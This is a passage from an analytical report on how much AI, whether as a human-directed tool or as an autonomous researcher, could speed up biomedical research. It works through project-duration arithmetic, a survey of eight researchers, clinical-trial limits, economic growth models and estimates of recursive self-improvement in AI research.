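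The calculation could overestimate or underestimate the project's length. It assumes that human work, AI work and experiments happen one after another, but a scientist could do some of the thinking while the cells grow. If people keep 10%, nearly all of their 2.4 months could in principle overlap with the three non-compressible months, and the project would take little longer than 3.6 months. Only decisions that don't depend on the experiment in progress can overlap with it. The calculation also assumes that a scientist is free whenever a result arrives. A scientist who oversees several projects will often be busy with another one, and each wait lengthens the project without increasing h.

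### How many projects one scientist can run

The same fraction limits how many projects a scientist can run. If each project still needs a fraction h of the attention it used to need, the scientist can run at most 1/h times as many, or ten times as many if h is 10%.

As h approaches zero, throughput improves much more than duration. Cutting the human share from 10% to 1% shortens the project from 6.0 to 3.8 months, but it raises the number of projects per scientist from 10 to 100 times the old number. The gain in throughput matters more for a forecast like Amodei's.

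This limit mostly doesn't apply to autonomous AI researchers, because their numbers grow with computing power rather than with the number of scientists. Even a level 4 system has review points, so its h is small but not zero. One week of review per 36-month project would make h about 1%.

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of AI-assisted work. The model treats a task as a long series of decisions, some of which are novel, meaning the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. Someone has to specify those decisions, check the output and correct the mistakes. Human effort therefore grows in proportion to the size of the task, even though a better AI reduces the effort per decision.

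In one of Liang's simulations, where 30% of the decisions are novel, an AI that is more accurate, easier to check and able to catch 80% of its own errors reduces human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. One unit is the work of specifying one novel decision, so 0.30 of the remaining 0.36 is specification, which accuracy does not reduce. Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. It might not hold if the AI learned what the person wanted during the work. The model also excludes AI that pursues its own goals, so it applies to tools and supervised agents but not to fully autonomous researchers.

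An AI's reliability determines how much checking people have to do. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. Under Liang's formula for checkpoints, a person would have to check its work about every 22 steps to keep each stretch at least 80% reliable, or every 223 steps if it got each step right 99.9% of the time. A capable, fast AI can therefore still need a lot of supervision if it makes occasional mistakes that it does not notice.

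Checking is also harder in some fields than in others. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, note that in mathematics and in searches for better programs, a computer can verify a solution almost immediately and at negligible cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so scientists have less opportunity to replace their own judgement with an automatic check. In the arrangement the paper describes, AI continuously reviews hypotheses against new results, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

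People can supervise more agents by checking only some of what they do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent but not with hundreds, so supervisors have to decide which agents deserve scrutiny. The agents also need rules for when to interrupt a person, which have to weigh the delay against the risk of an irreversible error. Such rules can reduce h considerably, but each decision that no longer reaches a person also makes the system more autonomous.

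### What eight biomedical researchers thought

Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight biomedical researchers who had led or coordinated studies published in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity* between 2020 and 2025. Each reported how long one of their projects took and how that time was divided among the nine tasks. They then judged whether AI could make each task 100 times as fast, or 25 times as fast for experiments. The survey asked them to imagine that everyone involved, including ethics committees, reviewers and journal editors, had maximum-level AI.

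The projects took 72 months on average, twice as long as the hypothetical project, but the time was divided similarly. Cognitive tasks took up 73% of it, compared with 67% in the hypothetical project. The table gives the average time for each task, calculated from the individual answers in the preprint, and the number of researchers who considered the proposed speedup too high, plausible or too low.

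| Task | Average months | Too high | Plausible | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge synthesis | 2.9 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Idea and hypothesis generation | 3.8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Experiment design | 4.6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethics approval and permits | 2.3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Experiment execution | 19.9 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Data analysis | 12.4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Results interpretation | 5.9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Manuscript preparation | 7.1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
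| Publication | 13.6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

One researcher did not rate experiment design, and another did not rate ethics approval.

The researchers were most sceptical about hypotheses, experiment design and experiments. An autonomous AI researcher would take over the first two decisions from scientists, but a scientist using AI as a tool would probably want to keep them, along with interpreting the results. In these eight projects, hypotheses, experiment design and interpretation took about 14 of the 52 cognitive months, or 27%. If scientists did these three tasks at the old pace and AI did everything else, the project would be close to the 25% row above, which has a speedup of about 3.8x.

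Most of the time spent on publication goes to waiting for other people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers typically spend about six hours on each review. If journals and ethics committees kept their present pace, they would account for about 16 of the 72 months, and the speedup could not exceed 4.6x however autonomous the AI was. This delay reduces throughput less, since a laboratory can start its next project while it waits. Other scientists can also read a preprint before a journal accepts the paper.

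The survey also asked what might keep AI from reaching its full speed. The researchers' most consistent concern was assimilation by the scientific community, meaning how fast scientists can absorb, verify and build on new findings. Four rated it a major limit, two a crucial one and two a moderate one. Human strategic direction concerned them less, with four rating it a minor limit, one an insignificant one and three a major one.

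The rating for strategic direction is weak evidence that approving each step slows research only slightly, because the survey defined the term as setting priorities, high-level goals, scope and criteria for success. People would still do these things for a level 4 system, and they take little time. Two other items are more relevant. Five of the eight rated human ethical judgement a major limit, and four considered human accountability major or crucial. One of the four commented that accountability is a decision for society, and that people probably won't want to be responsible for processes they can't see into.

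The same researcher described a project that spent 12 months optimising the wrong thing, and wrote that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money faster than a human one. More frequent human approval might not have prevented the mistake, since people made it. But the example shows that a project can lose more time to one wrong decision than a faster AI would save on many tasks.

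Eight researchers are too few to represent biomedicine, and their ratings are opinions about a scenario that nobody has seen. They also saw a table of published speedups before answering, which may have made the proposed factors seem more reasonable. Their doubts about hypotheses and experiments are therefore stronger evidence.

### Clinical trials

Hebenstreit and colleagues assume that researchers keep their present methods, but computer simulations could replace experiments, or AI could reduce the number of experiments a project needs. Either would shorten the non-compressible part, though how much is uncertain, especially for whole organisms. Martin Borch Jensen, the founder of Gordian Biotechnology, says in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* that AI will be held back wherever a question requires data that researchers can't produce at scale. According to the article,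 researchers still need living animals to see how several organ systems work together.

Clinical trials are the clearest example of non-compressible time. Patients have to take a drug for long enough to show whether it works and whether it harms them, and greater intelligence does not shorten that time. Liang notes that even if an AI designed the perfect drug in seconds, years of trials would remain. Two of the surveyed researchers made the same point about their own studies. One needed to measure an effect three months after an intervention. The other had to take blood from 200 people, and said this could not be done faster, partly for ethical reasons.

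The steps around a trial are easier to speed up. *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025), a paper on AI in clinical trials, describes how AI could find eligible patients in health records and grade medical images to assess disease progression. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that companies could cut the time between preclinical research and the first trial in people from about 24 months to between 12 and 15. This would be a 1.6- to 2-fold speedup, achieved by streamlining the work rather than through autonomous research.

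A hypothetical trial shows how little the level of autonomy matters in such cases. The trial takes 36 months, of which 24 are patient follow-up and 12 are planning, recruitment and analysis. A tool that made planning, recruitment and analysis twice as fast would shorten the trial to 30 months, a speedup of 1.2. An autonomous system that made them 100 times as fast would shorten it to 24.1 months, a speedup of 1.5, which is the most that accelerating this work could achieve. In the laboratory example, the corresponding speedups were 1.8 and 10.

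Amodei expects more effective drugs, which would shorten recruitment. They would shorten the 24 months of follow-up only if their effects also appeared sooner. Autonomous researchers could send many more drugs into trials at once, but each trial would need its own patients and follow-up period.

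## AI as substitute for or complement to researchers in growth models

Economists study how much AI could speed up science by modelling how an economy turns research into new ideas and how much AI adds to that research. In these models, the gain depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

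### How research effort becomes ideas

Charles Jones, a growth economist now at Stanford, set out the idea production function that most of this work still uses in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). The number of new ideas depends on how much research people do and on how many ideas they already have:

new ideas per year = δ × S^λ × A^φ

S is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. A is the stock of ideas, which economists infer from how productive the economy is, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is 0.75, they find only 1.68 times as many. The exponent φ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive φ means earlier discoveries help, as the microscope helped biologists. A negative φ means researchers have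 already made the easy discoveries and each further one takes more work.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δ × S^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as the stock of ideas grows, unless research effort keeps rising. Earlier growth models in effect set φ to 1, so more researchers meant permanently faster growth. Jones objected that the number of researchers had risen several-fold since 1950 while growth had not sped up.

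Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found the same pattern in detailed data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Maintaining the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones and Tonetti (2026) used these estimates to set λ = 1 and φ = −2 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* With φ = −2, doubling the stock of ideas cuts the growth that a given research effort produces to an eighth.

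### One unit of people and a hundred of AI

AI enters the function through S. Instead of counting only researchers, economists can let effort be a mix of human work H and AI work K, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution σ:

S = (½ H^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose H stays at 1 while K rises from 1 to 100. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2/(1/H + 1/K), which gives 2/1.01, or 1.98. At an elasticity of 2, it becomes (½√H + ½√K)², which gives 5.5², or 30.25. The same hundredfold increase in AI roughly doubles research effort at the lower elasticity and multiplies it by 30 at the higher one.

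| AI work (K), with H = 1 | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If AI (K) and human researchers (H) have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research effort cannot exceed 2 while H stays at 1. When AI is abundant, people are the scarce input. With K at 100, doubling H would nearly double effort, to 3.9, while another hundredfold increase in K would add 1%.

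Duplication shrinks both gains. With λ at 0.75, an effort of 1.98 yields about 1.7 times as many ideas per year, and an effort of 30.25 yields about 13 times as many.

How much progress that makes over a decade depends on φ as well. Suppose that the stock of ideas has been growing by 1% a year, that the number of researchers keeps rising just fast enough to hold it there, and that AI then multiplies the yearly output of ideas by m overnight. With φ at −2, the next ten years bring as much growth in the stock of ideas as this many years would have brought before:

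years of progress = (100/3) × ln(1 + m × (e^0.3 − 1))

The decade yields about 15 years of progress at the low elasticity and about 57 at the high one. The second figure is well short of 130 because ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. A φ of −1.25, which fits the same history better when λ is 0.75, gives 16 and 64. Changing only the elasticity thus moves the result from roughly the Genesis Mission's goal to the lower part of Amodei's range of 50 to 100 years. The equal weights and the hundredfold increase are arbitrary, and φ comes from data on the whole economy rather than on biology, so the match with the two forecasts is partly luck, and the size of the gap between them is more informative.

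### Why a low elasticity looks like a tool, and when it isn't one

If the elasticity of substitution between AI and researchers is 0.5, research effort falls to zero when nobody works on it, however capable the AI is. This case models AI as a human-directed tool, whose work counts only if someone chooses the question and judges the answer. At an elasticity of 2, AI alone would still supply an effort of 25, so research would continue without scientists, as it would with autonomous AI researchers. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) describes the first case, noting that computers invert matrices at lightning speed but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

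The parallel fails when the scarce input is something other than people. Suppose that AI and people are close substitutes in all the desk work of research, with the elasticity of 2 and the effort of 30.25 from the example. Suppose also that desk work combines with laboratory capacity, which stays at 1, at an elasticity of 0.5. Total effort is then 2/(1/30.25 + 1/1), or 1.94. An economist who saw only that a hundred times as much AI had not quite doubled research might wrongly conclude that the AI still needed scientists, when the constraint was laboratory capacity. A regulator who takes a fixed time to review each drug would have a similar effect. Giving the AI more autonomy would do almost nothing in either case.

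A low elasticity also does not always mean a small gain, because the ceiling depends on the weight on human work as well. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 2 if that weight is 50% and 10 if it is 10%. The ceiling of 10 equals the limit on projects per scientist when each project still needs a tenth of the attention it used to.

The elasticity may also change as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models firms that pay a fixed cost to train an AI system for a task and a smaller cost each time they use it. The model, fitted to computer vision, projects that 23% of firms, which employ 60% of workers, will automate by 2035. As they do, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1. If research followed a similar path, AI would at first look like a substitute for scientists, but the remaining work would be much harder to hand over to it.

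### Automating research one task at a time

A growth model that treats AI and researchers as two inputs cannot show what happens to scientists whose work AI takes over. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones addressed this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) by dividing production, including the production of ideas, into many tasks. Machines do a share β of them and people do the rest. The tasks are complements, so any task that stays slow holds back total output.

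When machines take over another task, the people who used to do it can move to the tasks that remain. If machines have unlimited capacity on their share, human research effort becomes more effective by a factor of

C = (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, automating half the tasks multiplies research effort by 4, compared with a ceiling of 2 in the simple mix, which kept scientists on the work they were already doing. The difference grows at lower elasticities. At 0.3, a tenfold rise in research effort requires AI to take over more than 99.5% of research, measured by cost, if scientists keep doing the same tasks, but only 80% if they can all move to the remaining ones.

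A person who spent years analysing images may be bad at choosing hypotheses, so the 80% is optimistic. Still, a tool that did the routine four-fifths of research while scientists spent all their time on the rest could in principle raise effort tenfold, even though people and AI are strong complements. This would also require far more laboratory capacity, which the formula treats as unlimited.

Under the same formula, with an elasticity of 0.3, automating 90% of tasks gives a factor of 27 and automating 99% gives about 720, so the last few tasks matter a great deal. These will probably include picking the research question and deciding whether to believe a result. In a task model, a scientist's approval counts as a separate, unautomated task, even if the AI did everything that led up to it. An autonomous AI researcher removes the need for a human to do these tasks.

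Aghion and his co-authors found that growth could become explosive, with the growth rate rising without limit, if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. If something essential is not automated, it limits this effect. Benjamin Jones later applied the argument to research in more detail. His *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models how changes in AI's abilities affect research outcomes and estimates "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase Amodei also uses. The model suggests that bottlenecks can limit the effect on growth even when AI automates research, and Jones proposes linking AI benchmarks to the opportunities in particular fields.

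### Jones and Tonetti's model of past automation

Until recently, growth models of AI showed what could happen but did not estimate how likely it was. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford fitted a task model to American data since 1950 and used it to project future growth. Their paper is a draft, and they warn that its numbers, which have already changed several times, may change again.

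In one growth model, either workers or machines can do any task, and firms automate a task once machines improve enough to do it more cheaply than workers. People and machines are therefore perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks are complements to one another.

To run the model on real data, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over. No such statistic exists, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list 150 essential tasks for each sector and judge how automated each one was in each decade. By this measure, the automated share in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over a little under 2% of the remaining tasks each year.

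Jones and Tonetti combined this with official statistics on output, labour and capital. Within individual tasks, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. They also calculated that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, while machines kept improving on the tasks they already did, about 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (growth not explained by extra workers or capital) would have disappeared. The tasks that had not been automated would have limited overall growth.

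The ChatGPT estimates are a weak basis for these numbers. When Jones and Tonetti assumed that automation had gone only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people fell from 3.6 points to 0.1. The elasticity of 0.3 is better supported by research on how firms combine capital and labour. A review of many studies gave an average of about 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also point out that computers' share of national income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if computing were a complement to everything else. None of this evidence is about how scientists and AI combine in research.

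### Unlimited software

Before running the full model, Jones and Tonetti asked what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities while nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that, as a general rule, unlimited output of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. The rule holds only at an elasticity of 0.5 and for small shares. At 0.3 the gain is less than half the share, and at 0.75 it is three times the share. The table applies the formula to larger parts of the economy.

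| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of costs (software) | 1.005x | 1.01x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| A third of costs | 1.11x | 1.19x | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| Half of costs | 1.19x | 1.35x | 2x | 8x |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that all cognitive work accounts for a third of costs, assuming that half of workers' earnings pay for it. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by just under a fifth. In the summer of 2026, Jones reached a similar figure from a different starting point. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of his essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, gives a gain of 19% from replacing half of all inputs. An elasticity of substitution of 0.2 would produce that gain.

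The calculation leaves out two effects that matter for science and that the full model includes. It keeps the other tasks at their old level, so the people who used to do the cognitive work don't move to anything else. It also gives a single jump in output and ignores any new ideas that unlimited cognitive work would produce, which are the point of automating research.

### Growth paths to 2060 and beyond

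In the full model, people spend part of the economy's output on research, and the resulting ideas make machines and workers better at their tasks. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. Research uses the same goods and services as everything else, so the same weak links slow it down. The model has no separate elasticity for research and does not explicitly include AI researchers.

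The simulations use two rates of machine improvement. In the first, machines keep improving as they have across private business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster. Each rate has three possible endings: about 3% of tasks always need people, the share that needs people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything.

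| Version | Setting | Growth | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026, σ = 0.5 | Private business | Accelerates for at least 75 years | 4% above trend in 2040, 19% in 2060 |
| March 2026, σ = 0.3 | Private business | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 3% above trend in 2040, 13% in 2060 |
| March 2026, σ = 0.3 | Computer industry | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |
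| May 2026 slides | "Moore's Law everywhere" | 13% by 2040 | Far above trend by 2060 |

When income becomes infinite, the model no longer describes anything real, but that point marks when growth would become extremely fast. Even in the March paper's fastest setting, reaching that point takes decades, because a few tasks that people do slowly limit output until machines take them over.

Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly it feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number Φ, which they approximate from the data:

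Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity at a task + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

The ratio that determines whether growth explodes is (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%)/3%, or about 1, for private business, and about 2 for the computer industry. Above 1 growth explodes, and below 1 it eventually settles down. In March the more exact value for private business was 0.95, which means growth climbs slowly towards 19% a year. In their January slides, Jones and Tonetti had used an elasticity of 0.5 and put the ratio at 1.40, which leads to infinite income after 178 years. The long-run prediction therefore changed from explosive growth to growth that settles down, largely because of a modest change in the elasticity, while the prediction for 2060 barely changed.

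With private-business settings, the three endings are almost indistinguishable for the next 75 years, whether or not machines ever take over the last 3% of tasks. This result follows from how the model treats time, so it isn't strong evidence against the importance of autonomy. The model automates tasks from easiest to hardest at a pace that fits history, so the hardest tasks come last by construction. A run in which autonomous AI researchers appear in 2028 would need different settings.

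The model also measures income, while Amodei's forecast is about biology and medicine. Conversable Economist argues that AI could bring much larger gains in health than in output, perhaps several decades of healthy life for the average person now alive. GDP counts the price of a cure but not the years of life it adds, so medicine could advance quickly while income per person stayed close to its old trend.

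### Objections to the weak-link argument

Charles Jones argues for gradual change mainly from history. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. People today have about 100 million times the computing power of the early 1970s on their desks, but their productivity has not risen in proportion. In his May slides he adds that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since DARPA, the American defence research agency, organised races for them, and that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

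Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but doubt that they will last. A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger's main objection is that automation arrives too late in the model. The data end between 2017 and 2023, so they barely reflect AI that can learn almost any task, and the long tail of tasks that resist automation may be an artefact of an era of single-purpose machines. Jones and Tonetti list work that people are likely to do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires.

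Most of this depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of the decade. The blogger cites measurements by the evaluation organisation METR, which show a rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and claims that the pattern will carry over to physical work. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are weak evidence about the work of electricians or laboratory technicians. The blogger also says that Jones and Tonetti's model would produce 30% growth under these timing assumptions. The dispute is therefore about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, a question the historical data cannot settle.

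The computer-industry setting partly answers the objection. It assumes that the whole economy automates at a pace that only one industry has managed, and growth still takes until about 2040 to reach 10%. But it only speeds up the old pattern and doesn't allow for a sudden change in which a single kind of AI becomes able to do most of the remaining tasks within a few years.

Critics also often object to the fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti reply that an invention can be treated as a new procedure for an old task, as when a GPS-guided tractor tills soil that people once tilled by hand. If tasks are complements, adding new ones would add weak links and could lower output. They also report that a version in which new goods bring new tasks gave many of the same predictions. Treating inventions as new procedures seems reasonable for research up to a point. A computer simulation that replaces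 an animal study is a new procedure for testing whether a drug is safe. Genome sequencing is harder to treat this way, because no laboratory did it by hand in 1950.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises how the model produces ideas. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines on every task, while in practice companies would direct research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are highest. If they succeeded, the slowest tasks would improve fastest and the bottlenecks would ease sooner. The single stock also rules out a separate feedback loop in which AI research speeds up AI research. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI, as a third way to do a task. This would matter most for research, because the supply of human scientists grows slowly and digital ones could be added faster.

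Coey also questions whether λ and φ would stay the same. AI might help scientists find and recombine earlier work, which would raise φ, or keep them from duplicating one another's searches, which would raise λ. If φ rose from −2 to −1, with λ at 1, research effort would have to grow by 2% a year instead of 3% to keep ideas growing at 1%. AI could produce this gain purely as a tool, since the gain requires only better-informed scientists. He says the evidence for such changes is still anecdotal, and that it is much easier to suggest extensions than to build the models.

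His last suggestion concerns how people use AI now. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, and that computers don't make people better at the tasks they still do themselves. Yet many scientists use AI to help with their own tasks, for instance to draft a protocol that they then correct. If the hardest research tasks turn out to be done by people and AI together, AI could strengthen the weak links without replacing anybody, and the model would understate what a human-directed tool can do. The model also can't compare such a tool with an autonomous researcher, because it doesn't include AI that advises. The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs build that distinction into their models.

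## Models that compare autonomous AI with AI that only advises

Most growth models change AI's autonomy only indirectly, by changing how easily AI can replace people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), for example, has a scenario called "AI as a tool", in which scarce human thinking limits the gain in output. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) instead hold the AI's knowledge constant and change only what it can do, so any difference between the two versions of their model comes from autonomy alone. AI agents can do everything a person with the same knowledge can do in one version, and can only give advice in the other.

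### Workers and solvers

Each person in the model has a knowledge level z between 0 and 1 and one unit of time, enough to pursue one project. Every project contains a problem of unknown difficulty, and a person with knowledge z can solve a fraction z of these problems. A project yields one unit of output if its problem is solved and nothing otherwise. People learn from experience and can't write down what they know, so a worker who gets stuck has to ask someone.

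Firms therefore divide people into workers, who pursue projects, and more knowledgeable solvers, who help workers when they are stuck. Each request takes a fraction h of a solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. The number of workers with knowledge z that one solver can support is

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If a request takes half a unit of time and workers solve 80% of problems themselves, one solver can support ten workers.

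In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can be co-workers, which pursue projects themselves, or co-pilots, which advise people on their projects. Non-autonomous agents can only be co-pilots, because of technical limits or regulation. The model assumes that computing power is plentiful, so there are more agents than people can work with.

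Autonomous AI then always produces more output, because agents with nobody to advise can work on projects of their own, while agents that can only advise sit idle. This idle capacity benefits the least knowledgeable people, since it makes advice free and they keep everything they produce with it. Agents that can only advise also don't compete with them for projects. Firms have to pay for the time of autonomous agents, which could be producing something instead of advising. The most knowledgeable people prefer autonomous AI because they can support a large team of agents. Agents that can only advise do no routine work for them and may compete with them as advisers.

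### A numerical case

Ide and Talamàs plot wages for the case where people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each request takes half a unit of time, and the AI can solve 85% of problems. Total output also depends on the number of agents, which this report assumes is three per person.

A person with no knowledge produces nothing alone. With an AI co-pilot, the same person solves 85% of problems and earns 0.85. If the AI is autonomous, its advice takes half a unit of an AI agent's time. The agent could have produced 0.425 by itself in that time, so the person keeps only 0.425 of the 0.85.

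Without help, the autonomous agents would fail on 15% of their projects. A person who can solve every problem can support 1/(0.5 × 0.15) = 13.3 agents, so this person adds 13.3 × 0.15 = 2 units of output and earns 2. The results for the whole economy in the table come from solving the model's equations and do not appear in the paper.

| Per person, in units of output | Before AI | AI that only advises | Autonomous AI |
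|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Earnings of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Average earnings | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Total output | 0.69 | 0.87 | 3.26 |

In a model by Ide and Talamàs, AI that only advises raises output by about a quarter, while autonomous AI multiplies it by 4.7. Most of the output of autonomous AI goes to the owners of the computing power, and people earn less on average than they would with AI that only advises. Ide and Talamàs say regulators therefore face a trade-off between output and inequality.

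With AI that only advises, nobody can pursue more than one project at a time, so output can't exceed one unit per person, however much the AI knows. The largest possible gain over the old economy is about 1.4 times. Autonomous AI has no such ceiling because output grows with the number of agents. The gain is entirely in throughput, since each project takes as long as before.

The results also depend on how much the AI knows. In the other case that Ide and Talamàs plot, it can solve only 42.5% of problems. Output would rise by less than 1% with AI that only advises and would be about 2.0 with autonomous AI. The least knowledgeable people would earn 0.27 with autonomous AI, less than before AI existed, because the agents would compete with them for work and the best solvers would move to supporting agents.

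### From firms to research teams

A laboratory resembles the firms in this model in some ways. Students and postdocs do most of the work and take unusual problems to its head, whose experience is hard to write down. The model plausibly explains why a senior scientist might gain more from a team of AI agents than from an AI adviser, and why an AI adviser might help a new student most. Its estimate of how much autonomy increases output applies less well to laboratories.

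The model's co-pilot answers questions but saves workers no time, so each person still runs one project. A human-directed tool that analysed data and drafted protocols on request could let a scientist run several, and the gap between AI with and without autonomy would then be smaller than in the table.

The model also assumes that agents detect when they are stuck, so nobody has to check projects that look successful. If research agents needed such checks, and checking took as long as helping, the expert in the example could support only two agents instead of 13.3.

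The model assumes that projects need only time and knowledge, so it leaves out laboratory capacity and patients, which can limit biology research no matter how autonomous the AI is.

Finally, the model takes projects as given, so no one in it decides what is worth studying. Its autonomous agents correspond to King's level 2 or 3, and the model can't show what a level 4 researcher would add by choosing the questions. In the model, solving one problem also has no effect on the next, and the AI's knowledge never changes. The last assumption fails for AI research, because its results can improve the AI researchers.

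### Recursive self-improvement

The fastest forecasts of AI-accelerated science rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. METR (2026) notes that some writers use the term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI doing the work without people. Anthropic uses it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says no system can do this yet. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues likewise conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

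Partial automation could still speed up AI research, so the size of the feedback matters more than whether it is called recursive self-improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid that term and model what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same.

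In the core feedback loop, better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same amount of training, and that model helps researchers find the next improvement. The measure of an algorithm is how little computing power a model needs to reach a given ability. By one simple measure, matching the 2019 language model GPT-2 took about 700 times less computing power in 2026.

The loop sustains itself if

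a + b × c > 1

Each letter gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. For a, it is the change in how much algorithms improve each year when they are already 1% better, like φ in the idea production function. For b, it is the change in that yearly improvement when AI is 1% more capable, and for c, it is the change in AI capability when algorithms are 1% better. If a + bc is 0.8, doubling the quality of algorithms multiplies their growth rate by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so growth slows. If it is 1.2, the same doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 1.15.

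Fully automating AI research therefore does not guarantee that progress will accelerate, because progress would still slow down if the difficulty of finding new improvements rose fast enough.

### An estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that they can fill it in with data:

return to research × response of research effort to AI × response of AI to algorithms > 1

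They take the return to research as 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate that AI's response to algorithms is about 6.5 on this scale. The remaining term, the gain in research productivity from each additional point on the index, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

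The estimated actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading that fourfold gain over 16 points gives a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point.

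The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and faster work on human tasks speeds up only part of research. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found the report's staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and people's poor record of judging their own speedup. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while 15% is less than twice 9%.

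However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If AI's benefit had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, the gain would have been 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% is uncertain as well. They list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the threshold changes with the choice:

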